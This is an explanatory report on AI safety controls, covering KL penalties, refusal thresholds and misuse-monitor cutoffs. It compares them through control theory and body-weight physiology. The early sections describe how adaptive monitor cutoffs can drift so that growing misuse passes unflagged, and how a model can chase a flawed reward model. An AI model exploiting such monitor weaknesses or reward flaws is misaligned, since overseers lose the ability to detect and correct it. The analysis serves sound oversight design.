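# Fixed thresholds versus adaptive settling points in AI safety controls

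## What can be fixed and what is left to move

Safety controls in AI systems often depend on numbers that somebody has to choose. During training, one number sets how strongly to penalize a model for moving away from the version it started as. Once the model is in use, another sets how harmful a request must look before a filter refuses it, and a third sets how suspicious the model's behaviour must look before an alarm goes to a human reviewer. A developer can choose such a number and leave it alone, or write a rule that keeps adjusting it to hold something else constant, such as the daily count of alarms.

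Much of the vocabulary for this choice comes from physiologists, who have argued for decades about whether a person's weight stays roughly level because the brain holds it to a target or because eating and energy use happen to balance there. Similar questions arise for temperature and blood pressure.

Fixed thresholds and adaptive settling points both hold one quantity steady and let another change. A developer who fixes the wrong quantity may see a steady number while the quantity that matters gets worse.

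### Three numbers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to produce answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, so a model that chases its score hard enough can end up with answers that score well and aren't good. A common precaution is a penalty for distance. *ClaHF* (2026), a framework for training classifiers, has it in this form:

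adjusted reward = reward − β × KL divergence

KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the trained model's outputs have moved from those of a reference model, here a frozen copy from before this stage of training. Suppose the reference model answers yes to a yes-or-no question half the time and the trained model answers yes 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If the trained model had moved only to 60%, it would be about 0.02. The divergence grows slowly at first and then faster as the model moves away. The KL coefficient, β, is the penalty per nat, which discourages large moves without forbidding any.

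*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a "last-resort hedge". A stronger penalty limits the damage a bad reward model can do but doesn't improve the reward model. The paper also points to recent large training runs that didn't use the penalty.

The refusal threshold applies while a model is in use. A classifier scores a request or an answer for harm, and if the score is above the threshold, the system blocks that text, refuses it or sends it to a weaker model. Somebody sets this threshold, just as somebody decides how much metal sets off an airport metal detector.

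Sometimes the model itself decides whether to refuse and there is no score to read, so researchers infer the threshold from its behaviour. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) infers it from H, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F, the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The model's separation, or ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, is z(H) − z(F), and its threshold is −½(z(H) + z(F)), where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, a hypothetical model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones has a separation of 2.56 and a threshold of 0. If it refuses 98% and 31% after an update, its separation is practically unchanged at 2.55, but its threshold has dropped to −0.78, which means that it refuses more readily but is no better at spotting harm.

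An AI agent is a model that takes actions such as running code or sending email, and a monitor is a separate system that reads what the agent is doing. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), the monitor gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10 at each point it checks, and the case goes to audit once the score reaches a chosen value, the monitor cutoff.

Lowering the cutoff makes the monitor miss less misuse but flag more harmless work. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If this rate is too high, false alarms can overwhelm reviewers, a danger that *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) includes in its definition of a usable monitor. The alarm budget is therefore the number or share of cases that can be flagged without overwhelming reviewers. Limited staffing sets such a budget even if no one has written it down. Pramod and colleagues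 treat the budget as a hard constraint and look for the monitor and cutoff that catch the most misuse while flagging no more than 10% of harmless cases.

A budget also needs a definition of a "case". *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps, in a harmless task with ten steps on which its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm during the task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An error rate that seems tolerable per step may therefore be unworkable for a reviewer who has to open the whole task each time.

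### Fix one and the other moves

Each of these numbers affects a corresponding outcome. The developer can fix either the number or the outcome, but not both.

| Safety parameter | If the developer fixes the parameter | If the developer fixes the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient | KL divergence settles where reward and penalty balance | The coefficient rises and falls to hold a KL target |
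| Refusal threshold | The share of requests refused varies with the requests | The threshold varies to keep that share constant |
| Monitor cutoff | The number of alarms varies with the traffic | The cutoff varies to keep the number of alarms constant |

Climate policy has the same structure. A carbon tax fixes the price of emissions and lets the quantity vary, while a cap with tradable permits fixes the quantity and lets the price vary.

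Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) faced the training version of this choice in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, where they compared models of very different sizes. Earlier work by Cundy and Gleave had held the KL coefficient constant. But the same coefficient gives different divergences at different sizes, so a comparison between sizes would have mixed up the effect of size with the effect of how far training had moved each model. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead set a KL target of 0.15 nats, a divergence that a controller tries to hold by changing the coefficient. In one run on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the coefficient ranged from 0.05 to 7.76, with a median of 0.13.

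When a paper reports a monitor's results "at a 1% false-positive rate", it has usually chosen a cutoff once, though the phrase can suggest that the rate itself is held fixed. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) selects the cutoff on a set of harmless traces (records of an agent's activity) to meet a limit of 1% or 5%, and then leaves it there. Even the initial choice is approximate. At the 1% setting, a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 flagged 23 of 3,846 harmless traces, about 0.6%, because its whole-number scores produce ties and no cutoff can split a tie.

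After a cutoff is set, the false alarm rate can still change. In one of Gao's tests, cutoffs meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases, even though Gao hadn't changed the cutoffs.

One reason an alarm rate can move like this is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system handles and those its developers tuned it on. A smoke alarm that works well in a bedroom will go off too often over a stove. Hollinsworth and colleagues found this problem in a lie detector, a classifier that reads a model's internal activity for signs of deception. When they trained it on one dataset and used it on another, false positives could rise to impractical levels.

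### Thermostats and lakes

The regulated variable is the quantity one wants to keep in a safe range. For a heating system, it's the room temperature. For an AI system, it might be the model's distance from its reference, or the rate at which harm gets past the monitor. That rate is hard to regulate because nobody can count the misses directly. Alarms are easy to count, so it's tempting to regulate them instead and hope that this also controls the misses.

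A set point is a target value given to a control system, such as the 20 degrees on a thermostat dial. The system measures the variable, compares it with the target and acts to reduce the difference. A settling point is the value at which opposing pressures balance without any target. Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues (2011), in *Set points, settling points and some alternative models*, use a lake as an example. The amount of rain doesn't depend on the lake's depth, but the outflow increases with depth, so the water rises until outflow matches rain and then stays level. If more rain falls, the lake settles at a higher level.

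The term "settling point" comes from a thought experiment on body weight that David Wirtshafter and John Davis published in 1977. Geary (2018), in *Jack Davis and David Wirtshafter on Settling Points and Parsimony*, describes a set point as an input to the system and a settling point as an output. The two can look alike from outside. If someone pumps water out of the lake and the rain keeps up, the lake refills to its old level, just as a thermostat brings a chilled room back to 20 degrees.

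Training with a fixed KL coefficient resembles the lake. The reward pushes the model away from its reference, the penalty grows with distance, and the divergence stops growing where the two balance. The fixed coefficient therefore produces a settling point, even though it sounds like the most rigid design. A fixed monitor cutoff lacks this feedback, because a high alarm count does not bring the count back down unless users or reviewers change what they do.

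Gain is how strongly a control system responds to a given gap or change. If two drivers each notice that their car is a foot off centre, the one who yanks the wheel has a higher gain than the one who nudges it. Gain also matters in systems without a set point. In the settling-point model that Geary describes, doubling the strength of the feedback halves the weight change that a given stimulus produces.

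Control effort is how hard a system works to hold the regulated variable steady. If a heated room stays at 20 degrees with a window open, the extra effort shows up in the gas bill but not on the thermometer. Ramsay and Woods (2014) make the same point about bodies in *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation*, where a regulated variable stays stable because the responses behind it change. In a training run with a KL target, the coefficient shows how much effort it takes to hold KL at that target.

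Homeostasis means keeping an internal condition stable by correcting departures from it, as when sweating cools an overheated runner. The American physiologist Walter Cannon first used the word in 1926 and defined it at length in 1929. Many textbooks now tie it to a fixed set point, but Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, trace that reading to the cyberneticists, who began studying feedback in both machines and animals in the 1940s. Cannon chose "homeo", from the Greek for "similar", rather than "homo", "same", to allow for variation. He gave a normal daily range of 36.3 to 37.3 °C for human body temperature.

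### Four designs

A developer setting one of these numbers can choose from roughly four designs: a fixed parameter, an outcome held at a target, a band, and a moving target. "Adaptive" is a loose word for the last three, which can go wrong in quite different ways.

With a fixed parameter, the coefficient or cutoff stays at its chosen value while the outcome varies with conditions. The danger is that nobody monitors the outcome.

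An automatic rule changes the parameter to hold an outcome at a target. *ClaHF* cites a 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues for such a rule, which adjusts the KL coefficient to keep the divergence close to a target. The rule also keeps the coefficient between a minimum and a maximum. If the coefficient stays at either limit, the parameter is effectively fixed again, perhaps without the developer noticing. If a rule instead holds a monitor's number of alarms constant and misuse doubles, the rule raises the cutoff and the extra misuse goes through.

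A band is a range with a lower and an upper limit. The system does little within that range and acts strongly outside it. In a greenhouse, for example, a heater might come on below 5 degrees and the vents might open above 30. The idea corresponds to Speakman and colleagues' dual intervention point model of body weight, which has no target and two limits that can shift independently. The system responds little to slow movement inside a band, which is fine if the limits are in the right places.

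Engineers sometimes use similar words for a different kind of control. *Pixelis* (2026), a system that trains a model to reason about images, keeps KL divergence in a "corridor" from 0.10 to 0.20. Its rule steers towards the midpoint, 0.15, and adjusts the coefficient even when the divergence is inside the corridor. The corridor is therefore closer to a target with a stated tolerance than to the greenhouse example.

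A moving target is a set point that experience, prediction or decision can change. Some thermostats lower their own setting at night. In a fever, the standard bodily example, the body raises the temperature it defends and shivers to reach it. Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, gives simulated animals a set point for energy that starts at 0.7, falls as a stress signal rises, and drifts back when the signal levels off. Khan also keeps the set point between 0.5 and 1.0. Without limits like these, a target can keep falling as conditions worsen, and the system will never report a gap between the two.

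Physiologists call regulation by moving targets allostasis. Sterling and Eyer introduced the term in *Allostasis* (1988) as an alternative to homeostasis. They described it as "stability through change", meaning that an organism keeps itself working by changing its set points and responses to meet expected demand. For example, a person's body might maintain a higher blood pressure in a stressful setting than in a calm one. Researchers still disagree about the term. Sterling and Eyer meant efficient regulation, but Ramsay and Woods describe how others came to use it for regulation that harms the organism, and some critics think homeostasis already covered everything useful in it. This report uses the original meaning.

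### Rules and people

People change these numbers too. A team that reads a month of complaints and then raises its refusal threshold has retuned a fixed parameter, which stays the same until the next such decision. An automatic rule may adjust its setting after every training batch or every hour of traffic, without anyone deciding on each change. A person can also ask why alarms have doubled, and may conclude that the cutoff should stay where it is because the misuse is real. A rule whose only input is the alarm count can't distinguish real misuse from false alarms.

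A team that loosens its cutoff by hand every time the review queue overflows is acting like an adaptive rule that holds the number of alarms at a target, only more slowly. Each step looks reasonable, but after a year the cutoff may be at a level that no one would have approved at the start.

Drift is a slow change in a target or balance that no one decided on and that ordinary readings may not show. For example, a thermostat with an ageing sensor can display 20 degrees, matching its dial, while the room is at 22. A monitor that adjusts its cutoff to hold alarms at 100 a day can drift in the same way. During a long rise in misuse, the cutoff rises too, and the daily count stays at 100.

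## What control theory predicts for each design

Control theory is the mathematics of feedback. Engineers use it to design thermostats, cruise controls and autopilots, and it can show how a fixed parameter, a target, a band and a moving target each respond to the same change in conditions. The lake is a convenient test case because one equation is enough to model it.

### The lake in numbers

Call the water level L, the rate of rain S and the rate of outflow kL. The level changes at the rate

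dL/dt = S − kL

and stops changing when inflow equals outflow, which happens at L = S/k. With S = 100 and k = 1, the lake settles at 100. If the rain then increases to S = 120 and nobody intervenes, the lake rises to 120. With time in days, it stands at 112.6 after one day and 119 after three.

In the fixed-parameter design, k stays constant while the level changes. A fixed KL coefficient in training corresponds roughly to k.

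Wirtshafter and Davis's account of body weight has the same form. In the equations that Geary supplies for it, a constant stimulus to eat, s, pushes weight up, and feedback of strength h pushes back harder as weight rises. A time t after the stimulus begins, weight has changed by

(s/h)(1 − e^(−ght))

The constant g converts the signal into weight and affects how fast weight changes, but not where it stops. As the exponential term fades, weight settles at s/h, so a 20% stronger stimulus raises the settling point by 20%, just as 20% more rain does for the lake. The values of s and h determine the settling point, but no part of the system contains it, so it counts as an output rather than an input.

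Suppose an engineer now installs a pump and gives it a target, r, of 100. The simplest rule is proportional control. The pump removes water at a rate K(L − r), where K is the gain, and adds water if the level is below the target. The lake comes to rest when the rain equals the natural outflow plus the pumped outflow:

S = kL + K(L − r), so L = (S + Kr)/(k + K)

With K = 4, the level is (120 + 400)/5 = 104.

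The pump misses its target even when it works correctly. It must remove 16 units a day to hold the lake at 104, and it removes that much only because its gain multiplies the gap of 4 between the lake's level and the target. At exactly 100 the pump would switch off and the lake would rise again. A higher gain narrows the gap (K = 19 gives 101), but no finite gain closes it. Geary uses this result to argue against the set-point theory of body weight, asking, "if the observed weight is not the set-point weight, why call it that?"

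Integral control does reach the target. The pump's rate now depends on the accumulated gap, so it keeps rising while the lake is too high and keeps falling while the lake is too low. The lake returns to 100, with the pump running at a constant 20.

Åström and Murray (2020) prove in *Feedback Systems* that if a system with integral control comes to rest, its error must be zero. If a constant nonzero error remained, the accumulated error would keep growing, and the controller's output would grow with it, so the system couldn't be at rest. The proof needs no model of the system, but it does assume that the system comes to rest.

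Operators of early proportional controllers removed the remaining gap by hand, by changing an adjustable constant called the reset value. Engineers later automated this, and one of the first forms of integral control was called "automatic reset". Integral action is now the norm in industry. In a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong that Åström and Murray cite, 98% of the controllers had it.

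Once the lake is back at 100, the only sign of the heavier rain is the pump's constant effort of 20. A faulty gauge causes the same problem as the thermostat's ageing sensor. If the gauge reads 5 too high, an integral controller will hold the lake at 95. A proportional controller also passes most of the error on to the lake level. *PID Control*, a textbook treatment, shows that a measurement error affects the result as strongly as a change in the target does, which is one reason to avoid very high gains.

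With the band, the pump does nothing between 90 and 110, and outside that range it applies the same gain of 4 to the distance from the nearer limit. The lake then comes to rest at L = 112, the solution of 120 = L + 4(L − 110). If the rain had increased only to 105, the lake would have risen to 105 and the pump would have stayed off.

Under steady pressure, the lake settles just beyond the upper limit of its band. Speakman and colleagues predict much the same for body weight, with people ending up at their upper limits under a constant push towards weight gain. Whoever sets a band should therefore expect steady pressure to keep the system at or near a limit.

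| Design | Level after the rain increases | Control effort |
|---|---|---|
| No controller | 120 | 0 |
| Proportional control, target 100 | 104 | 16 |
| Integral control, target 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Band from 90 to 110 | 112 | 8 |

In every row, the level and the effort add up to 120. All the rain has to leave, either because the lake is higher or because the pump is working harder, and the design determines only how much each contributes.

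### When the target follows the level

So far the target has stayed at 100. Now let it move slowly towards whatever the level happens to be:

dr/dt = (L − r)/T

T is the time over which the target adapts, say 30 days. Such a rule can look sensible, because if the lake has stood at 104 for a month, 104 may be its normal level.

With a proportional pump, the lake settles at the same level whether the pump's gain is 4 or 4,000. The target stops moving only when it equals the level. There is then no gap, so the pump is off, and a lake with its pump off settles at S/k, which is 120.

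The gain does affect how long this takes. The lake settles within a day or so, much faster than the target moves, so the level is always close to (S + Kr)/(k + K). Putting that into the rule for the target gives

dr/dt = (S − kr)/(T(k + K))

The target therefore approaches S/k exponentially, with a time constant of T(k + K)/k. For a gain of 4, that is 5T, or 150 days. The lake starts at 104, reaches 114 after 150 days and is almost at 118 after 300. For a gain of 19, the time constant is 600 days.

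Meanwhile the controller's readings improve, even though the rain hasn't changed. The gap between level and target shrinks from 4 to 0, and the pump's effort falls from 16 to 0, but the lake is now 16 higher than when the pump was working hardest. An operator who watched only the gap and the pump's effort would conclude that the heavy rain had passed.

Some engineers build this behaviour on purpose with a washout filter, which passes on changes in a signal and blocks the steady part. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives the equations for one. The filter keeps a running value that follows its input and subtracts that value from the input, so its output goes to zero once the input settles. The pump with the drifting target is feedback through such a filter, with r as the running value. According to Hassouneh and Abed, the benefits of washout filters include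 leaving a system's resting points where they were and using no control energy once the system is steady. A washout filter is therefore ideal for steadying a system around a resting point that nobody knows in advance, but it won't keep a lake below 110.

A control system that sets its target from past values of the quantity it regulates gives no lasting protection, because it counters sudden changes but its target shifts to match permanent ones. A monitor that recomputes its cutoff from last month's scores has this weakness if those scores include the misuse it should catch.

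Protection lasts only if some part of the control stays fixed as the level changes. A cap on the target is enough, because if r can't rise above 105, the lake stops rising at (120 + 420)/5 = 108.

Integral control is a partial exception, because the accumulated gap can also, in effect, preserve a record of where the target began. Suppose the target drifts as before, and the pump's rate grows each day by 0.1 for every unit of gap. The same gap moves both the target and the pump, so the pump's rate is always 0.1 × 30 = 3 times the distance the target has moved. The lake then comes to rest when 120 = L + 3(L − 100), at 105. But if the accumulated total leaks away, even slowly, the lake still ends at 120.

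### The costs of adjusting

A lake without a pump moves smoothly to its new level and stays there. Adding a controller makes other kinds of trouble possible.

One is overshoot, in which the level passes the target on its way back. If the integral pump has a fixed target of 100 and its rate grows each day by 1 for every unit of gap, the lake rises to 110.9 after the rain increases, falls past the target to 98.2 and then settles. If the pump responds four times as strongly, the first peak is only 107.1, but the lake then drops to 96.8 and climbs back to 101.4 before settling. If it responds at a quarter of the original strength, the lake never dips below 100 but first rises to 114.7.

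Delay makes this worse. Suppose the proportional pump with a gain of 4, which held the lake at 104, reads the gauge only once a day and runs at a constant rate in between. The lake then stands at 112.6, 85.3 and 144.3 on successive days. The swings keep growing because each correction, though right when the gauge is read, is much too large by the end of the day. With daily readings, the gain has to stay below about 2.2 to prevent this.

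Most real systems have some delay. Åström and Murray simulate proportional control of a process with three lags in a row. Gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 50%, 33% and 17% of the requested change, with more oscillation each time. At a gain of 8 the system becomes unstable, so the gain cannot be raised enough to make the error negligible.

A controller can also respond to how fast the error is changing, which amounts to a short-term forecast of the error. This derivative action can damp the swings. But it also amplifies measurement noise, and only about 4% of the controllers in the Guangdong survey used it.

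Windup happens when a controller with integral action reaches the limit of what it can do. Suppose the pump can remove at most 15 units a day. With rain at 120, the lake can't get below 105, so a gap of 5 remains and the accumulated total keeps growing. Even when the total corresponds to a pumping rate of 65, the pump still runs at 15. If the rain now falls back to 100, the pump should slow down at once. Instead, it runs at full capacity for more than four days while the total falls from 65 to 15, and the lake drops to about 85, far below the target of 100.

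Åström and Murray demonstrate windup in a simulated car with cruise control. Five seconds into the run, the car meets a hill so steep that it loses speed even at full throttle. It is back at its set speed after 25 seconds, but the accumulated error keeps the commanded throttle above its maximum, so the car overshoots its target speed and doesn't settle until 40 seconds. The usual remedy is to feed the difference between the commanded and actual throttle back into the accumulated error, which stops it from growing. A rule that adjusts a KL coefficient can wind up in the same way if it limits only the value it applies. Limiting the stored coefficient prevents this.

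The pumps so far have had fixed gains. In adaptive control, the controller also adjusts its own parameters as data come in. Much of the early work was for autopilots, including the one on the X-15, a rocket plane that crashed in 1967. But good control produces uninformative data, just as an hour on a straight road teaches a driver little about how the car corners.

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) gives the condition for avoiding this. The data must be "persistently exciting", meaning that they vary enough within every window of some fixed length to determine all the parameters. Otherwise, the output can be exactly right while the parameters are wrong. Disturbances can then push the parameters further from their correct values, because the adjustment rule accumulates errors much as an integral controller does.

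Their survey includes an example of where this leads. In a simple system, each deviation from the resting value is (a − bθ) times the one before, where θ is a parameter that the controller learns. With a = b = 1, deviations die out for any θ between 0 and 2. At θ = 1 they vanish in one step. Near 2 they change sign at every step and hardly shrink, and above 2 they grow. When the output is calm, it gives almost no information about whether θ is 1 or 1.9, so noise can move θ towards 2. The output then starts to swing violently. The swings give the controller enough information to correct θ, and the output stays calm until noise moves θ towards 2 again. Engineers call this bursting. A long quiet record is therefore weak evidence that an adaptive controller has good parameters.

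One solution is to disturb the system on purpose so that the data stay informative. Feldbaum pointed out in 1960 that this creates a conflict between probing a system to learn about it and handling it cautiously, and that too much of either interferes with the other. A monitor that learns its cutoff from confirmed misuse faces a version of this problem when confirmed cases are rare.

Another way to prevent parameter drift is to stop adapting when performance is good enough. Paredes Salazar and Goel (2026), in *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression*, tried this on a half-metre aluminium beam. One shaker made the beam vibrate 20 times a second, and an adaptive controller drove a second shaker to cancel the vibration, adjusting its 30 coefficients every five milliseconds. The controller suppressed the vibration, but it kept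 adjusting afterwards, the coefficients drifted, and suppression got worse. In a second run, the controller froze its coefficients whenever a running average of the vibration was below 0.05 millimetres, and both the coefficients and the beam stayed steady.

The freezing rule applies a band to learning, since adaptation restarts if the vibration rises back above the threshold. The evidence for it is still narrow, because Paredes Salazar and Goel tested one beam at one frequency, set up their simulation to make drift likely, and left a general proof to future work. They also list older remedies, which have their own drawbacks. Limits on the parameters work only if somebody knows where to set them. A leak that pulls the parameters back towards zero can bias them, and in the lake it would also erase the integral pump's record of its original target.

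### Telling the models apart

All of this follows once the design is known. Working backwards from behaviour to design is much harder, and sometimes impossible.

One lake has the proportional pump, with a target of 100 and a gain of 4. A second lake has no pump and no target, only a wide outlet at a height of 80 that releases 5 units a day for every unit of water above it. At water level L, the total outflow is L + 4(L − 100) from the first lake and 5(L − 80) from the second, and both equal 5L − 400. The two lakes therefore respond identically to any pattern of rain. No record of rain, level and outflow, however long, could show which one has the target, so someone would have to inspect the lakes for the pump.

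Wirtshafter and Davis preferred to explain body weight with a settling point because it assumes less than a set point. A set point for weight would have to be a process in the brain, and they thought only the discovery of that process would justify believing in it. Four decades later, Geary reported that nobody had found the process and that the data were still too thin to decide. Preferring simpler theories is a reasonable way to choose what to test first, but it isn't evidence that the body works in the simpler way.

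A return to an old level, like that of the refilled lake, is also weak evidence of a target. Speakman and colleagues show how body weight could return without one. In their example, a man who normally eats 12 megajoules a day goes on a diet of 9. He loses weight until his smaller body burns only 9, and regains it when he goes back to eating 12.

Theory can still help by predicting how a system will respond when someone disturbs one part of it. *Rules for body fat interventions based on an operating point mechanism* (Bar, Karin and colleagues, 2023) describes weight with two curves. One gives the body fat that results from a fixed daily amount of food, and the other gives how much an animal chooses to eat at a given level of fat. The animal settles where they cross. Exercise shifts the first curve, so fat should fall while eating rises. Blocking leptin, a hormone from fat tissue that suppresses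 appetite, shifts the second, so fat and eating should both rise, with eating overshooting at first. Published rodent experiments fit these predictions. But the curves would cross whether or not the brain held a target, and the paper calls the crossing an "operating point" to avoid the terms "set point" and "settling point".

A lasting disturbance is a more direct test of integral action. If the rain stays at 120 and the lake still returns to exactly 100, something in the system is probably accumulating the error. If the lake settles at 104, a proportional pump and a wide outlet are both still possible. The result also depends on how long the test runs. With the drifting target and a gain of 4, the lake would be held at just under 105 in a one-week test but would be at 120 after two years.

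## Experiments on body weight

For more than 70 years, researchers have starved, overfed and drugged people and rats and recorded how their weight responded. They usually present the results as support for a set point or a settling point, but "settling point" can mean two things. In the lake version that Speakman and colleagues describe, the amount a person eats doesn't depend on body fat, and weight levels off only because a bigger body burns more energy. In Wirtshafter and Davis's version, appetite also weakens as weight rises, but there is still no target weight.

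An experiment can therefore test whether the body actively resists weight change, beyond the passive effect of its size, and, separately, whether it does so by regulating its weight towards a fixed target. The evidence is strong for active resistance but much weaker for a fixed target.

### Evidence for active resistance

The stability of adult weight, often cited as a sign of precise control, could also arise without a controller. Speakman and colleagues calculate that an average western European man who gains half a kilogram in a year has eaten only 0.27% more energy than he used. The surplus is about 9 kcal a day, roughly the energy used in walking 150 metres. But a lake with no controller also has nearly equal inflow and outflow once it has settled. A yearly average also hides day-to-day changes. Americans, for instance, gain weight faster between Thanksgiving and New Year than during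 the rest of the year.

The Minnesota Experiment, which Keys and colleagues published in 1950, is better evidence. Volunteers of normal weight ate a very low-calorie diet until they had lost 25% of their body weight. Their weight loss eventually plateaued, as it would in a passive system. After the diet they regained weight rapidly, which suggests that they were eating more than before it. In a purely passive system, they would have gone back to their old eating habits and slowly returned to their old weight.

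In a 1997 reanalysis, Dulloo and colleagues linked the overeating to how much fat each volunteer had lost and, to a lesser extent, how much lean tissue, as one would expect if depleted tissue drives appetite. But they attributed just as much of the overeating to the volunteers' reaction to restriction itself, so the experiment doesn't cleanly measure how strongly lost tissue drives appetite.

Dieting also lowers people's resting energy use by more than the lost tissue would predict, which slows the weight loss. Overfeeding has the opposite effect. Fernández-Verdejo, Ravussin and Galgani, in *Body weight regulation models in humans* (2025), describe an experiment in which people overate for six weeks and then ate as they liked. Over the next six weeks, they lost an average of 55% of the weight they had gained.

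In 1953 Kennedy proposed that fat tissue sends a signal to the brain, which compares it with a target and adjusts eating and energy use. Researchers discovered such a signal, leptin, four decades later. It acts on brain regions that affect energy balance, and people who can't make working leptin eat enormous amounts and become severely obese. Leptin therefore connects body fat to appetite, as Kennedy predicted, but this doesn't show that the brain compares leptin with a target, because an appetite that weakens as leptin rises would have the same effect.

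### Evidence against a fixed target

A fixed target for body weight does not easily explain why populations have grown heavier. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues report that the worldwide adult obesity rate rose from 4.6% in 1980 to 14.0% in 2019. Speakman and colleagues report that obesity is most common among the poorest people in rich countries and among the richest in developing ones. People also tend to gain weight when they go to college, get married or move from Asia to a western country.

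Defenders of the theory can reply that these circumstances raise the set point. Speakman and colleagues object that if television and marriage can change it, "then it is not a 'set' point". Taken literally, this goes too far, since a thermostat that lowers its own setting at night still has a target at every moment. The stronger objection is that nobody can measure the set point independently of body weight. If researchers infer a new set point from each new weight, the theory cannot predict weight, because it would fit any result.

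Leptin also limits body weight less effectively than a simple thermostat model requires. People with obesity already have plenty of it. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues cite a trial in which injections raised blood leptin to 19 times the level in the placebo group, yet caused only moderate and highly variable weight loss. Set-point theorists explain this as leptin resistance, a reduced response to the hormone.

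However, surroundings alone don't explain why people who share them differ in weight. Speakman and colleagues estimate that genes account for about 65% of the variation in body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). Among Pima people, BMI ranges from about 16 to 36 in a remote part of Mexico and from about 16 to 70 in the United States. The lowest BMI is about the same in both places, but the highest is almost twice as high in the United States.

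De Castro and Plunkett's general model of intake regulation produces a defended weight without a set point. It adds up many influences on eating, including some that respond to what the person has eaten, such as hunger signals, and some that do not, such as the surroundings. In a simulation, doubling one of the environmental influences made weight oscillate and then settle 7% higher. The model then kept weight at the new level, and it predicts that after a diet people will overeat until they regain what they lost. Overeating after starvation is therefore evidence that feedback controls eating, but it does not show that the body has a set point.

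DeBenedictis, Nymo and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in the Homeostatic Appetite System After Weight Loss Reflect a Normalization*, tested more directly whether a person's old weight still affects their appetite after weight loss. They followed 34 adults with obesity who lost 17% of their weight and kept it off for a year, and compared them with 33 people without obesity who had similar amounts of fat and lean tissue. If the dieters' bodies were still regulating towards their old weight, they should have been hungrier than the comparison group.

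The dieters' hunger after meals increased, and their fasting level of ghrelin, a hormone that stimulates hunger, rose by about 70%, but neither was measurably higher than in the comparison group. Their appetite seemed to match their new weight. This result counts against a personal weight target that stays high after weight loss, although the study was small enough to miss a modest difference. However, several hormones that signal fullness remained lower in the dieters, which is harder to reconcile with a return to normal.

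### Measuring the gain of appetite

It is hard to measure how strongly appetite responds to weight loss in people on a diet, because they know that they are dieting and may change their eating for that reason. Polidori, Sanghvi and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem in *How strongly does appetite counter weight loss?* by using data from a trial of canagliflozin, a diabetes drug that makes the body lose glucose in urine. The 153 patients who took it lost energy every day for a year without being directly aware of the deficit.

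Polidori and colleagues used a mathematical model to calculate the patients' food intake from their changing weight, rather than measuring it directly. For each kilogram lost, intake rose by about 100 kcal a day above its starting level, more than three times the corresponding change in energy use. Later work uses 95 kcal. In control terms, this increase per kilogram is the gain of appetite.

A gain this large greatly reduces weight loss. Suppose a drug removes 300 kcal a day from the body, and energy use falls by 25 kcal a day for each kilogram lost. If appetite stayed the same, weight would stop falling after a loss of 12 kg. If appetite also rose by 95 kcal a day for each kilogram lost, weight would stop falling after a loss of 2.5 kg.

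Hall (2023), in *Physiology of the Weight Loss Plateau after Calorie Restriction, GLP-1 Receptor Agonism*, used the same idea to explain why people stop losing weight under very different treatments. The treatments were a calorie-restricted diet, gastric bypass surgery, and two drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide, that mimic gut hormones and reduce appetite. Both drugs act on the receptor for the hormone GLP-1. Hall described each treatment with two numbers, the push, which is the set amount by which the treatment reduces eating, and the gain, which is how much eating increases for every kilogram lost. He then adjusted both numbers until his model matched the average weight curve from a published trial.

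The table gives Hall's fitted values. The last column shows the approximate loss at which weight levels off, which is the push divided by the sum of the appetite gain and the 25 kcal response of energy use.

| Treatment | Push (kcal a day) | Appetite gain (kcal a day per kg lost) | Approximate loss at plateau (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calorie restriction | 830 | 82 | 8 |
| Semaglutide | 1,300 | 49 | 18 |
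| Tirzepatide | 1,560 | 48 | 21 |
| Gastric bypass | 3,600 | 58 | 43 |

Dieters reach a plateau after about a year even if they try just as hard throughout. At first they eat about 800 kcal a day less than before the diet. As they lose weight their appetite grows, so the same effort cuts their intake by less and less, which can look from outside as though they have given up. An analysis of a commercial weight-loss programme found the same pattern, according to Medical Xpress' *Study with diabetes drug measures how extra calories caused weight loss plateau* (2016).

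The drugs and the surgery exert a larger push, but in Hall's fits they also weaken the feedback. If semaglutide had left the feedback gain at 95, its push of 1,300 kcal would have produced a loss of about 11 kg instead of 18. The size of the push doesn't affect when weight plateaus, but weaker feedback delays the plateau, which helps explain why people on these drugs keep losing weight for well over a year.

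These results are preliminary. Hall fitted two adjustable numbers to each average curve, and for the drugs he had no measurements of eating or energy use to check the fits against. His model also predicts no regain while the push and the gain stay constant, so it needs another assumption to explain why people often regain weight.

Still, the plateaus provide a version of the lasting disturbance test. The canagliflozin patients' appetite rose in proportion to the weight they had lost, and Hall's weight curves level off well below where they began. If appetite worked like an integral controller with a fixed target, weight would have returned to its old level even with the treatment still in place. For at least a year or two, then, appetite behaves like proportional feedback. A much slower integral response could still exist. Someone who regains weight in the fifth year of a diet may be showing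 such a response or trying less hard, and it is impossible to tell which from their weight alone.

### Two curves in rats

A weight curve reflects both how food affects fat and how fat affects appetite. Experimenters can separate these effects in rats by controlling exactly how much each rat eats.

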